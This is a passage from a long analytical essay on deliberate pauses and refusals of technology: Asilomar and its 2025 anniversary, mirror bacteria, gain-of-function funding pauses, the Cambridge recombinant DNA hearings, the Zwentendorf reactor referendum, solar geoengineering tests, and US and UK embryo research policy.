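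The direction of the technology hardly changed. Biologists went on to do most of what they had wanted to do, and drug companies now make insulin with engineered microbes. Commercial development was under way before the meeting. Cobb reports that a few weeks earlier Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. On the scale of effect, recombinant DNA research was delayed, then made subject to conditions, and redirected only towards safer bacteria.

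Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the pause unnecessary from the lack of accidents, because nobody at Asilomar could have known how things would turn out. The lack of accidents also does not show that the precautions prevented any. The better defence of the precautions is that they delayed the field by at most two years, at a time when its leading scientists could not say how large the risk was, and the field went on to grow for decades.

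### The narrow agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling the participants that it would deal with hazards, and not with whether anybody should do genetic engineering at all, what society might use it for, or how to keep it out of weapons. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

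The choice of participants reinforced the choice of topics. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who had signed the letter, but he could not come. He suggested a younger colleague, whom they turned down because they wanted senior scientists. Even on safety, the participants' expertise was narrow. Anderson complained that hardly anyone there had handled dangerous pathogens, and the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky said the meeting lacked ecologists with a global view.

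Leaving out weapons seemed reasonable at the time. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention was to take effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. The Soviet programme shows that the treaty had not settled the matter. But some of the meeting's guests were keeping that programme secret, and it is hard to see what 150 biologists could have done about it.

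The organisers argued in their defence that a wider agenda would have prevented any agreement. They feared that if they failed to agree on safety, Congress or a regulator would respond to public alarm with sweeping restrictions that would be hard to change later. The meeting itself gives their argument some support, since participants who shared a profession and had only one question to settle still argued until the lunch bell. Even Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who listed the meeting's faults and suggested inviting health, environmental and labour organisations, admitted that opening it up risked losing control of the issues.

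The anniversary meeting in February 2025 came close to testing the alternative. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, conceived it partly to respond to criticism of the original 1975 meeting. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes his welcome address, in which he said that people remember 1975 in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist exercise. About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. They discussed weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and public involvement.

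The participants did not reach a common position. Groups drafted nearly 30 statements, which they called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of participants endorsed. Two of these, on using genetic engineering in conservation, only laid out the arguments on each side. Cobb, who took part, notes that there was no debate about altering human embryos and little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had highlighted those.

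This fits the view that a narrow agenda makes agreement easier, but the two meetings differed in other ways. In 1975 researchers had already stopped work and wanted permission to resume, so they had a strong incentive to agree. Nobody in 2025 was waiting for a decision. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, also points out that very few people did this kind of work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. Agreement like that of 1975 might be hard to reach today even at a single-issue meeting.

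The social scientist Benjamin Hurlbut makes a deeper objection in an anniversary essay for Science, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He thinks the idea that scientists should govern themselves is Asilomar's real legacy, more than its specific rules. In his view, self-government may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but it has eventually bred distrust. Events after 1975 give him some support. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, hearings, lawsuits and protests. In 1977 the mayor of Cambridge went to Washington to complain that he had not been invited to a symposium on who should control the research.

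But it is hard to blame Asilomar for much of this. Peterson shows that quarrels over science's place in society, sharpened by the Vietnam War, began before the experiments. Scientists' exclusive control was also brief, because by 1979 NIH had enlarged its advisory committee to 25 members and reserved a third of the places for nonscientists. Hurlbut's criticism applies better to how people have since used Asilomar as a model. They tend to remember the meeting by the beach and its vote, but forget that the rules lasted partly because NIH opened them to public comment and tied them to grants.

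### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are now trying to act even earlier. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are almost always left-handed, and natural DNA is usually right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the handedness of all these molecules reversed. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that such organisms remain hypothetical.

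In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a longer technical report alongside the article. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the predators and viruses that limit natural bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could cause disease in people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how scientists in other countries have since taken up the subject.

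Some research funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at making mirror bacteria, which affects the researchers who depend on them. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but its call does not bind any laboratory or government. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board addressed the risks in 2026.

Almost everyone in the debate opposes making a complete mirror bacterium, but they disagree about the research that could lead to one. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Several speakers at the National Academies workshop in September 2025 thought these molecules offered large benefits and few risks. One suggested that research should perhaps stop short of making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery with which a cell builds its proteins. Another thought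 there could be significant technical hurdles between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell. If so, banning mirror ribosomes would mean giving up useful research for little extra safety.

The speakers also disagreed about when to decide. James Smith, who works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted clear milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on ways of reducing the risk. Smith's fund requested the workshop, and some of the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning advise it. The proceedings record individual opinions and do not claim a consensus. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

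Existing rules may not help much in deciding which research to restrict. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that oversight often depends on which organism or genetic sequence a researcher uses, which works poorly for synthetic cells because they don't fit the usual categories. Tucholski would instead base oversight on what a system can do and where people intend to use it. Under that approach, a mirror molecule that cannot reproduce would face very different rules from a mirror cell that can.

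The lack of evidence is a harder problem than it was in 1975. The scientists at Asilomar also complained that they needed to do the experiments they feared to find out how dangerous they were. But they could begin with weakened bacteria and relax the rules as results came in. Nobody can safely learn how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild by releasing one. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to isolated mirror molecules, as some workshop speakers proposed, but this would leave most of the ecological questions unanswered. One speaker asked whether artificial cells could be designed to pose no danger, an idea similar to Brenner's in 1975.

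It is too early to credit the warning about mirror bacteria with stopping anything. It came in good time and funders have acted on it, but nobody can make mirror bacteria and hardly anyone wants to, so they would probably not exist now even without the warning. A better test will come when researchers are close to making a useful precursor, such as a mirror ribosome, and have a reason to want it.

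### A pause that came after the investment

Deliberation about research that makes pathogens more dangerous started later, after some of the experiments had been done. In 2011 it emerged that teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

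By then, laboratories, staff, grants and careers depended on this work. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. Virologists argued that the experiments helped them watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics replied that an escaped virus could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. Cobb describes such research as having no commercial implications, so a technology can become hard to stop even without an industry behind it.

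The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. As with recombinant DNA, the research was delayed and then made subject to conditions. Regulators could loosen the recombinant DNA rules within a few years because experiments showed that most of the feared hazards were small. No comparable evidence settled the argument over pathogens, where the danger lay in what the experiments were designed to produce. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to again suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until they had written a new policy.

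## Local communities that could refuse laboratories, reactors and climate experiments

Some projects need a building permit, a lease or a public vote in a particular place, so the people there can refuse them. The residents of Oklahoma City had no such power over the sonic booms above them. Local refusal can stop a project, but is less likely to if the developers can easily find another site.

### The hearings in Cambridge

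In February 1976 Harvard University ran a classified ad in a Cambridge, Massachusetts, newspaper announcing a meeting about plans to "renovate" laboratory space. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) points out that the ad did not mention recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of NIH's four containment levels. Several Harvard biologists thought it unsafe, but few people outside the university noticed until 8 June, when a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

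After Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned of Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory, the city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, before overflowing crowds. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a record of the hearings, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know the abbreviations. He asked why the research belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what would go down the drains.

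Vellucci enjoyed the spectacle, but he also shifted the debate from laboratory practice, the focus at Asilomar, to public health. Massachusetts cities had long held broad powers to prevent anything that might make their residents ill. In a 1980s dispute over toxic chemicals, the state's highest court confirmed that a city's health rules could be stricter than federal law.

At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause. Some later accounts say the pause covered all recombinant DNA research, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written at the time, says it covered only work at the P3 and P4 levels. The group, whose open letter had not been discussed at Asilomar, complained that other experiments were continuing at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.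 According to Time's *Doomsday*, the two universities agreed to the pause at the council's request. The council later extended the pause by three months and then by another 30 days.

### A jury of residents

The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on it. He explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the issue had come to the city through scientists' disagreement and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

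Sullivan instead appointed nine residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None was a research biologist. The city's health commissioner, the board's first chairman, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

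The board had to decide only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. Members could hire consultants and ask for the laboratory plans. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months from NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and critics. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports at least 35 witnesses and another 25 hours of deliberation. According to the local news site Cambridge Day (2026), the members ran the board like a jury and heard arguments from both sides.

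Sheldon Krimsky, the historian of the controversy, was a member, and he later wrote that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and assumption rather than data. Some members also doubted that the results of safety tests done under ideal conditions would hold in an ordinary working laboratory. This was a good objection that people could raise without being biologists.

In January 1977 the council received the board's unanimous recommendation that the research go ahead under added conditions. The board had concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known, according to The Economist's *One city’s concern*. Its most important condition was that all P3 experiments use weakened bacteria that met a standard called EK2. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this strict enough for P4 experiments. The chairman, Daniel Hayes,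 replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 and that the precaution would cause researchers little trouble, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work.

On 7 February the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's conditions 9–0. Vellucci voted in favour and filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contained these rules, among others:

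- Laboratories had to write safety manuals, train all their staff, and test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect escaped organisms in their workers, including in the gut, and report any unusual illness to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee needed at least one community member with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee had to approve it separately.
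- Nobody could do experiments that NIH considered too hazardous for P3 with EK2.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the facility.

Park and Thacher call these rules significantly stricter than NIH's, while the Crimson calls them only slightly more stringent. Both descriptions are defensible, because most of the duties imposed little burden but the ban on the most hazardous work affected at least one prominent scientist. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told his provost that he wanted to do research that NIH allowed and Cambridge did not.

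### What the pause cost

In December 1976 Baltimore predicted that many leading researchers would leave Cambridge unless the council lifted the ban. McGinn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, found little sign of this at Harvard. The chairman of its biology department knew of nobody who would leave because of the ban, which had directly affected only one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis.

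Maniatis had just become an assistant professor and never moved into his laboratory. He went to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where his group worked in a former kitchen and made the first full-length copy of a mammalian gene. Harvard University's *Tom Maniatis* recounts that he was reluctant to accept a post at the California Institute of Technology until he read that Cambridge had extended the pause. He moved there a month later, stayed until 1981 and then returned to Harvard. He thought the pause might have helped his career, because it freed him from teaching and administration.

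Harvard therefore lost a productive scientist for about five years, but his experiments went ahead elsewhere. The pause had little other effect on Harvard, because its P3 laboratories would not be ready until June 1977 anyway (The Harvard Crimson, *DNA Is Here to Stay*). MIT's had been ready since late December. Even after the pause ended, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took important gene-copying experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared the city's rules would delay him. Councillor Barbara Ackermann had said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, they would do it in "their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

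### Why companies came to prefer Cambridge

Local rules mattered more to the first biotechnology firms than to universities, because the firms did not depend on federal grants. In 1980 Biogen, one of these firms, was looking for a site for an American laboratory. An investor warned that Cambridge's committee would restrict the company, and it considered several neighbouring cities. But in internal documents that Scheffler quotes, a Biogen vice president preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, whereas nobody could predict what the other cities would do.

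By then the rules hardly existed, because a 1978 ordinance had repealed them by accident. Biogen worked with the city to write new ones. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a yearly review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the city could then close at any renewal. The council passed the new rules 8–1 in April 1981, with an annual inspection in place of the review.

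Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried two cities that had no rules on recombinant DNA. In Somerville, next to Cambridge, about 200 residents came to discuss its plans. The company's founder, Mark Ptashne, said he would be willing to swallow anything the laboratory made, but this did not reassure them. The city seemed ready to consider banning the research, so the company gave up on the site. It opened a laboratory in Boston despite a campaign by residents who were already fighting a hospital power plant. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge.

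The two companies' histories are good evidence that they valued settled rules, but weaker evidence that the rules built the industry. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge, whatever its rules. Biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where firms looked for towns that would leave them alone. By 1980 most experts thought the original fears exaggerated, so the rules forbade little that a company wanted to do. The rules probably removed an obstacle that would otherwise have driven some firms a few miles away.

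Cambridge delayed the research by seven months and then imposed conditions on it. The delay affected only Cambridge, but other communities copied the conditions.

### A finished reactor that never opened

In 1972 builders began work on Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Four years later the government started a campaign to explain the safety and benefits of nuclear power. The campaign set off a public argument instead, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. The government then agreed to a referendum, which it expected to win clearly, according to *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*, an account by the Austrian conservation group Naturschutzbund.

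On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted against opening the plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.5% to 49.5%, on a turnout of 64%. (*The Year 1978*, on the power station's website, gives the slightly different count announced that evening.) A switch of about 15,000 votes would have reversed the result. The finished plant, which had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, never produced electricity. In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for the country's energy supply. Some politicians tried to reverse the ban, but their efforts faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

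Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had said he would resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE disputes this, citing a 1980 poll of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still opposed opening the plant. The poll makes it unlikely that opposition to the reactor was mostly opposition to Kreisky, but the margin was so small that even a few protest votes could have decided the result.

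The voters who tipped the result against Zwentendorf also lived about as far from the plant as anyone in Austria. Opposition was much stronger in the west of the country than in the east, where the plant stood. In Vorarlberg, at the far western end, about 85% voted against it, and people there were campaigning against a Swiss reactor near the border as well.

In Switzerland, campaigners proposed giving the regions around each planned reactor a binding vote, and in 1976 they submitted more than 120,000 signatures. Among the government's objections, according to the referendum database Swissvotes, were that regional votes would bind the federal authorities in carrying out a federal law, and that approval would need a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so anyone who stayed at home would count as a no. At Austria's turnout, a reactor would have needed about 78% of the votes cast. Swiss voters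 narrowly rejected the proposal in 1979. Local protest still helped to stop a reactor planned at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, but the country kept its other reactors and got about 40% of its electricity from them in 2008.

In 1987 Austria opened a coal-fired power station near Zwentendorf, built there partly to use the power lines already in place for the reactor. Voters in the referendum had decided only on the reactor, not on what would replace it. Their vote stopped nuclear power in Austria, but some of the country's electricity then came from coal, which kills people through air pollution.

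### Whether refusals kept nuclear power expensive

Opposition in many places may also have kept reactors expensive where nobody refused them. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, argues that new technologies usually get cheaper by a roughly constant fraction each time the total built doubles. If that fraction is 10%, going from 10 reactors to 80 takes three doublings and cuts the cost of each by 27%, whereas stopping at 20 cuts it by only 10%. AI Impacts says that nuclear power followed such a curve until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small experiments with design. Builders then learned more slowly and costs stayed high, which became another reason not to build.

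The argument that lost experience kept reactors expensive is plausible, but France is evidence against it. France built more than fifty reactors in quick succession under a single state-owned utility, and they did not become steadily cheaper. AI Impacts also says that safety oversight raised construction costs in the United States tenfold. If that is even roughly right, the rules directly made each plant more expensive, and lost experience explains only part of the cost. The loss of Zwentendorf can hardly have affected costs, since one medium-sized reactor would have added little to the world's experience.

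### Outdoor tests of reflecting sunlight

Some scientists want to know whether fine particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the Earth this way could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. It also says that climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented the research. The proposed outdoor tests were far too small to affect the climate. Three of the best-known tests ended for different reasons, only one because a local government refused.

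In 2011 the British SPICE project planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon tethered a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. Its public funder had set up a staged review, and an independent panel had to be satisfied before the test could go ahead. The panel accepted that the test was safe and legal but wanted more work on public engagement and on how people might eventually use the technology. The funder postponed the flight, while campaign groups called for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He cited the lack of rules for such research and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application involving people connected to the project. Ethical objections helped delay the test, but the patent issue makes it impossible to say that they caused the cancellation.

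Researchers on Harvard's SCoPEx project hoped to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment and released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology was too dangerous to develop and that nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, so it acted on the lack of consultation without having to decide whether the technology was too dangerous to develop. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

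Alameda, California, used its control over a site to stop a climate experiment. In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier docked in the city, to study how such particles might brighten clouds over the ocean. City officials, who had received little warning, ordered a halt, saying the work breached the ship's lease. Consultants for the city found no measurable health risk from the spray, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the experiment resume. Safety therefore does not explain the refusal well. Poor notice and distrust of climate engineering both played a part, but the vote does not show how much each mattered.

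AI Impacts considers this kind of opposition circular, because people oppose the tests on the grounds that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and without tests nobody can. That is a fair criticism when the question is how the particles behave. But many of the opponents worried more about what years of global use would do to rainfall and who would control the global temperature, which a test with two kilograms of dust could not have shown.

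The British government's research agency ARIA has tried to learn from the earlier disputes. In 2025 it announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. Teams must publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor test. Private companies have no such obligation to a public funder. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which makes ownership a more pressing issue than it was for SPICE.

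A refusal may achieve little when a project can move easily. Make Sunsets, a small American company, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. After it launched some in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Within weeks the company was launching balloons in Nevada. Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans, but the company can move its launches to another state because it needs only a few balloons and an open field.

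## Funding bans and licences for embryo research in the United States and Britain

National governments can also refuse a technology, as the United States and Britain did in different ways with research on human embryos. The American government mostly withheld its own funding but left everyone else free to pay for the research. Britain made it a crime to experiment on a human embryo without a licence, whoever funded the work. Both were responding to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in 1978. Scientists wanted to study embryos to improve the technique, and their experiments usually destroyed them.

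### American funding bans

The American dispute began over research on fetuses. In the early 1970s the press reported that Scandinavian scientists had experimented on tissue from aborted fetuses and that NIH was paying for some fetal research, and protesters marched in Washington. Cook-Deegan recounts that in 1974 Congress suspended federal research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a new national commission had reported. The suspension exempted research meant to help the fetus survive. The commission recommended allowing research that might benefit the fetus or carried minimal risk, and applying the same standard whether or not the woman planned an abortion. The government adopted these rules, and most fetal research continued.

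Federal regulations barred funding for IVF research until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported in 1979 that new grants had stopped in August 1975 and that experiments had virtually ceased without them. The board's thirteen members, who included doctors, scientists and ethicists, held hearings around the country. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board Panel Tests Test Tube Baby* reported that the board concluded the research was ethically acceptable.

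The health secretary never accepted the board's recommendations. In 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission, and the board closed. By then, according to the Guttmacher Institute, it had not approved any IVF applications. The regulations still required its approval, so the budget decision barred IVF research from federal funding for the next thirteen years, although the government's own ethical advisers had argued against a ban.

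| Decision | What federal money could not pay for | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act of Congress, 1974 | Most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion | A commission reported and rules replaced the pause |
| Closure of the ethics board, 1980 | IVF research | Congress removed the obstacle in 1993 |
| President Clinton's order, 1994 | Creating embryos for research | Congress passed a wider ban |
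| Budget clause, 1996 | Creating embryos for research, or destroying them in it | Congress kept renewing it |
| President Bush's decision, 2001 | Research on embryonic stem cells obtained after 9 August 2001 | President Obama repealed it in March 2009 |

In 1994 an NIH panel recommended funding some embryo research, including some on embryos created for research. Within hours, President Clinton rejected funding for research on embryos created for that purpose, but he did not comment on the other recommendations. Republicans had just won control of Congress, and they soon attached a broader ban, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, to the NIH budget. In the floor debate, supporters of the ban compared the research to Nazi atrocities, and opponents invoked the Flat Earth Society.

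Expert panels recommended permitting IVF in 1979, transplants of fetal tissue in 1988 and embryo research in 1994. Each time, politicians or their appointees rejected all or part of the recommendation. Formal ethical advice therefore had little influence on American funding after the 1970s, whereas the public argument over abortion had a great deal.

### Research in private clinics

Members of Congress knew that embryo research would continue with private money, and it did. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 at a privately funded clinic in Virginia. Patients' fees and donations also paid for experiments elsewhere. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that by refusing to fund the research, the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could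 not even monitor the work. NIH had governed recombinant DNA largely by attaching rules to grants, but it could not do the same for embryo research because it gave no grants for it.

The federal funding ban affected which research people did. A National Academies report found that IVF treatment was limited by ignorance of basic reproductive biology, partly a result of the loss of federal funding for the research. Clinics had a commercial reason to raise their success rates, but less reason to pay for years of work on why so many early embryos fail to develop.

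Supporters of the ban could fairly reply that they had never expected to stop the research, but wanted to keep the government out of something that many taxpayers considered killing. The policy worked by that standard, since Cook-Deegan knew of only one possible breach, though it did little to protect embryos.

### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely in the laboratory and turn into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, so Thomson used private money. Government lawyers then decided that Dickey–Wicker covered the destruction of the embryo but not later work on the cells. In 2001 Bush compromised by funding research only on cell lines that already existed, so that federal money would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos.

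Many scientists predicted that the United States would fall behind. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, tested this by comparing the American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells with the American share in two similar fields, other stem cells and RNA interference (a method of silencing genes that arose at about the same time). The policy did not touch either field, so a smaller share of the papers on human embryonic stem cells would suggest that it had held Americans back.

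| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was no smaller. Papers from the United States lagged at first, but states began to fund the research in 2005 and were spending $250 million on it by 2007. The work became concentrated in those states, especially California, and American scientists collaborated more with colleagues in countries with flexible rules. The policy reduced the activity it targeted, obtaining new cell lines, but Vakili and colleagues describe the reduction as small.

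These figures may understate the damage. Americans had started the field, so an average share could mean they had lost their lead. The policy may also have had a lasting effect on which cells scientists used. California set up its research fund partly so that scientists could use newer lines, yet *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* found that 171 of 185 studies the fund supported still used lines that Bush had approved. The old lines may have been good enough, or laboratories may have been too used to them to switch.

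The bottom row of the table is more striking, because countries with restrictive rules produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on embryonic ones. Many of these countries restricted the research itself, not just its funding. The gap is too large to dismiss, although Vakili and colleagues had to use judgement in classifying countries, and public attitudes may have discouraged scientists as much as the law did.

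### Whether the limits led to reprogrammed cells

Some defenders of the 2001 policy credit it with the discovery of a way to make cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells without destroying embryos. Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi did this with ordinary mouse cells in 2006, and Yamanaka's team did it with adult human cells in 2007. If the American limits had pushed scientists towards this method, deliberation would have redirected the technology as the policy's supporters hoped.

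The history does not support a strong version of this claim. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where American funding rules did not apply. The idea was also older than the policy. *Ten years of progress and promise of induced pluripotent stem cells* traces it to 1962, when John Gurdon replaced the nuclei of frog eggs with nuclei from tadpoles' intestinal cells and grew tadpoles from them. Reprogramming also depended on research with embryonic stem cells, which were Yamanaka and Takahashi's reference point, according to *Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)*. A complete ban on studying these cells might have delayed the discovery.

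A weaker version is more plausible. Japan had its own restrictions, which *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* dates to September 2001, and Yamanaka has said that seeing an embryo under a microscope made him want to find another way. Ethical concern therefore seems to have influenced his choice of problem, though not through American funding rules. Those rules may have encouraged American laboratories to adopt the method. Thomson's team in Wisconsin reported reprogrammed human cells in the same month as Yamanaka's team.

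### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. It heard from about 300 organisations and individuals with relevant expertise and received 695 submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes two camps with incompatible demands. One held that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation. The other saw an early embryo as a cluster of cells, or at most a potential person, and wanted research to continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive.

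The committee looked for a rule that people could accept despite disagreeing about when a person begins to exist, a question it did not try to settle. In 1984 it recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Members had also considered day 5, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, and day 11, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed day 14 because the primitive streak, a faint line of cells that marks where the body's axis will be, appears at about that time. Day 14 is also roughly the last point at which an embryo can split into twins, so McLaren argued that before then there is not yet one particular individual.

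Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since an embryo is much the same on day 13 as on day 15. Opponents of research also rejected the argument about twins, on the grounds that a flatworm cut in half can become two flatworms even though it was already a flatworm before. Three members of the committee refused to endorse any embryo research. Cavaliere replies that the committee's task was to find a workable public rule and keep people's trust, which didn't require a consistent theory of the embryo. This is a better argument for having some limit than for setting it at 14 days, though a law does need a number that inspectors can check.

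The 14-day limit originated in the United States, where the ethics board that the government later allowed to lapse proposed it in 1979, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out. Almost every country with rules permitting embryo research now uses some version of it, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

Parliament could easily have banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to prohibit it, but the bill failed, only because opponents used up the time available. Scientists and patients' groups campaigned for the next five years, while a voluntary authority inspected laboratories. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence, and in Britain an expert committee's compromise did become law. Many more MPs voted in 1990 than in 1985, so the two results do not measure how many changed their minds.

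### How the licences work

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991. A clinic needs a licence from the HFEA to create embryos for treatment, and a laboratory needs one for each research project. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The HFEA inspects premises and can suspend or revoke a licence, but it cannot impose fines.

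In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the fertility specialist Robert Winston said the regulator was no longer fit for purpose. He said that its inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed, and that one of Europe's best embryologists gave up embryo research as a result. Ruth Deech, a former chair of the regulator, answered that other countries had admired and copied its model. Neither is a neutral witness, but Winston's story suggests that licensing can drive away research that the law allows.

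For a long time the 14-day limit itself did not stop any research. The ethicist Anna Smajdor notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026) that when the limit was agreed, nobody could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than a few days. The limit began to matter in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments. The law required the British team to stop, while the American team did so out of respect for an international norm.

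### Mitochondrial donation

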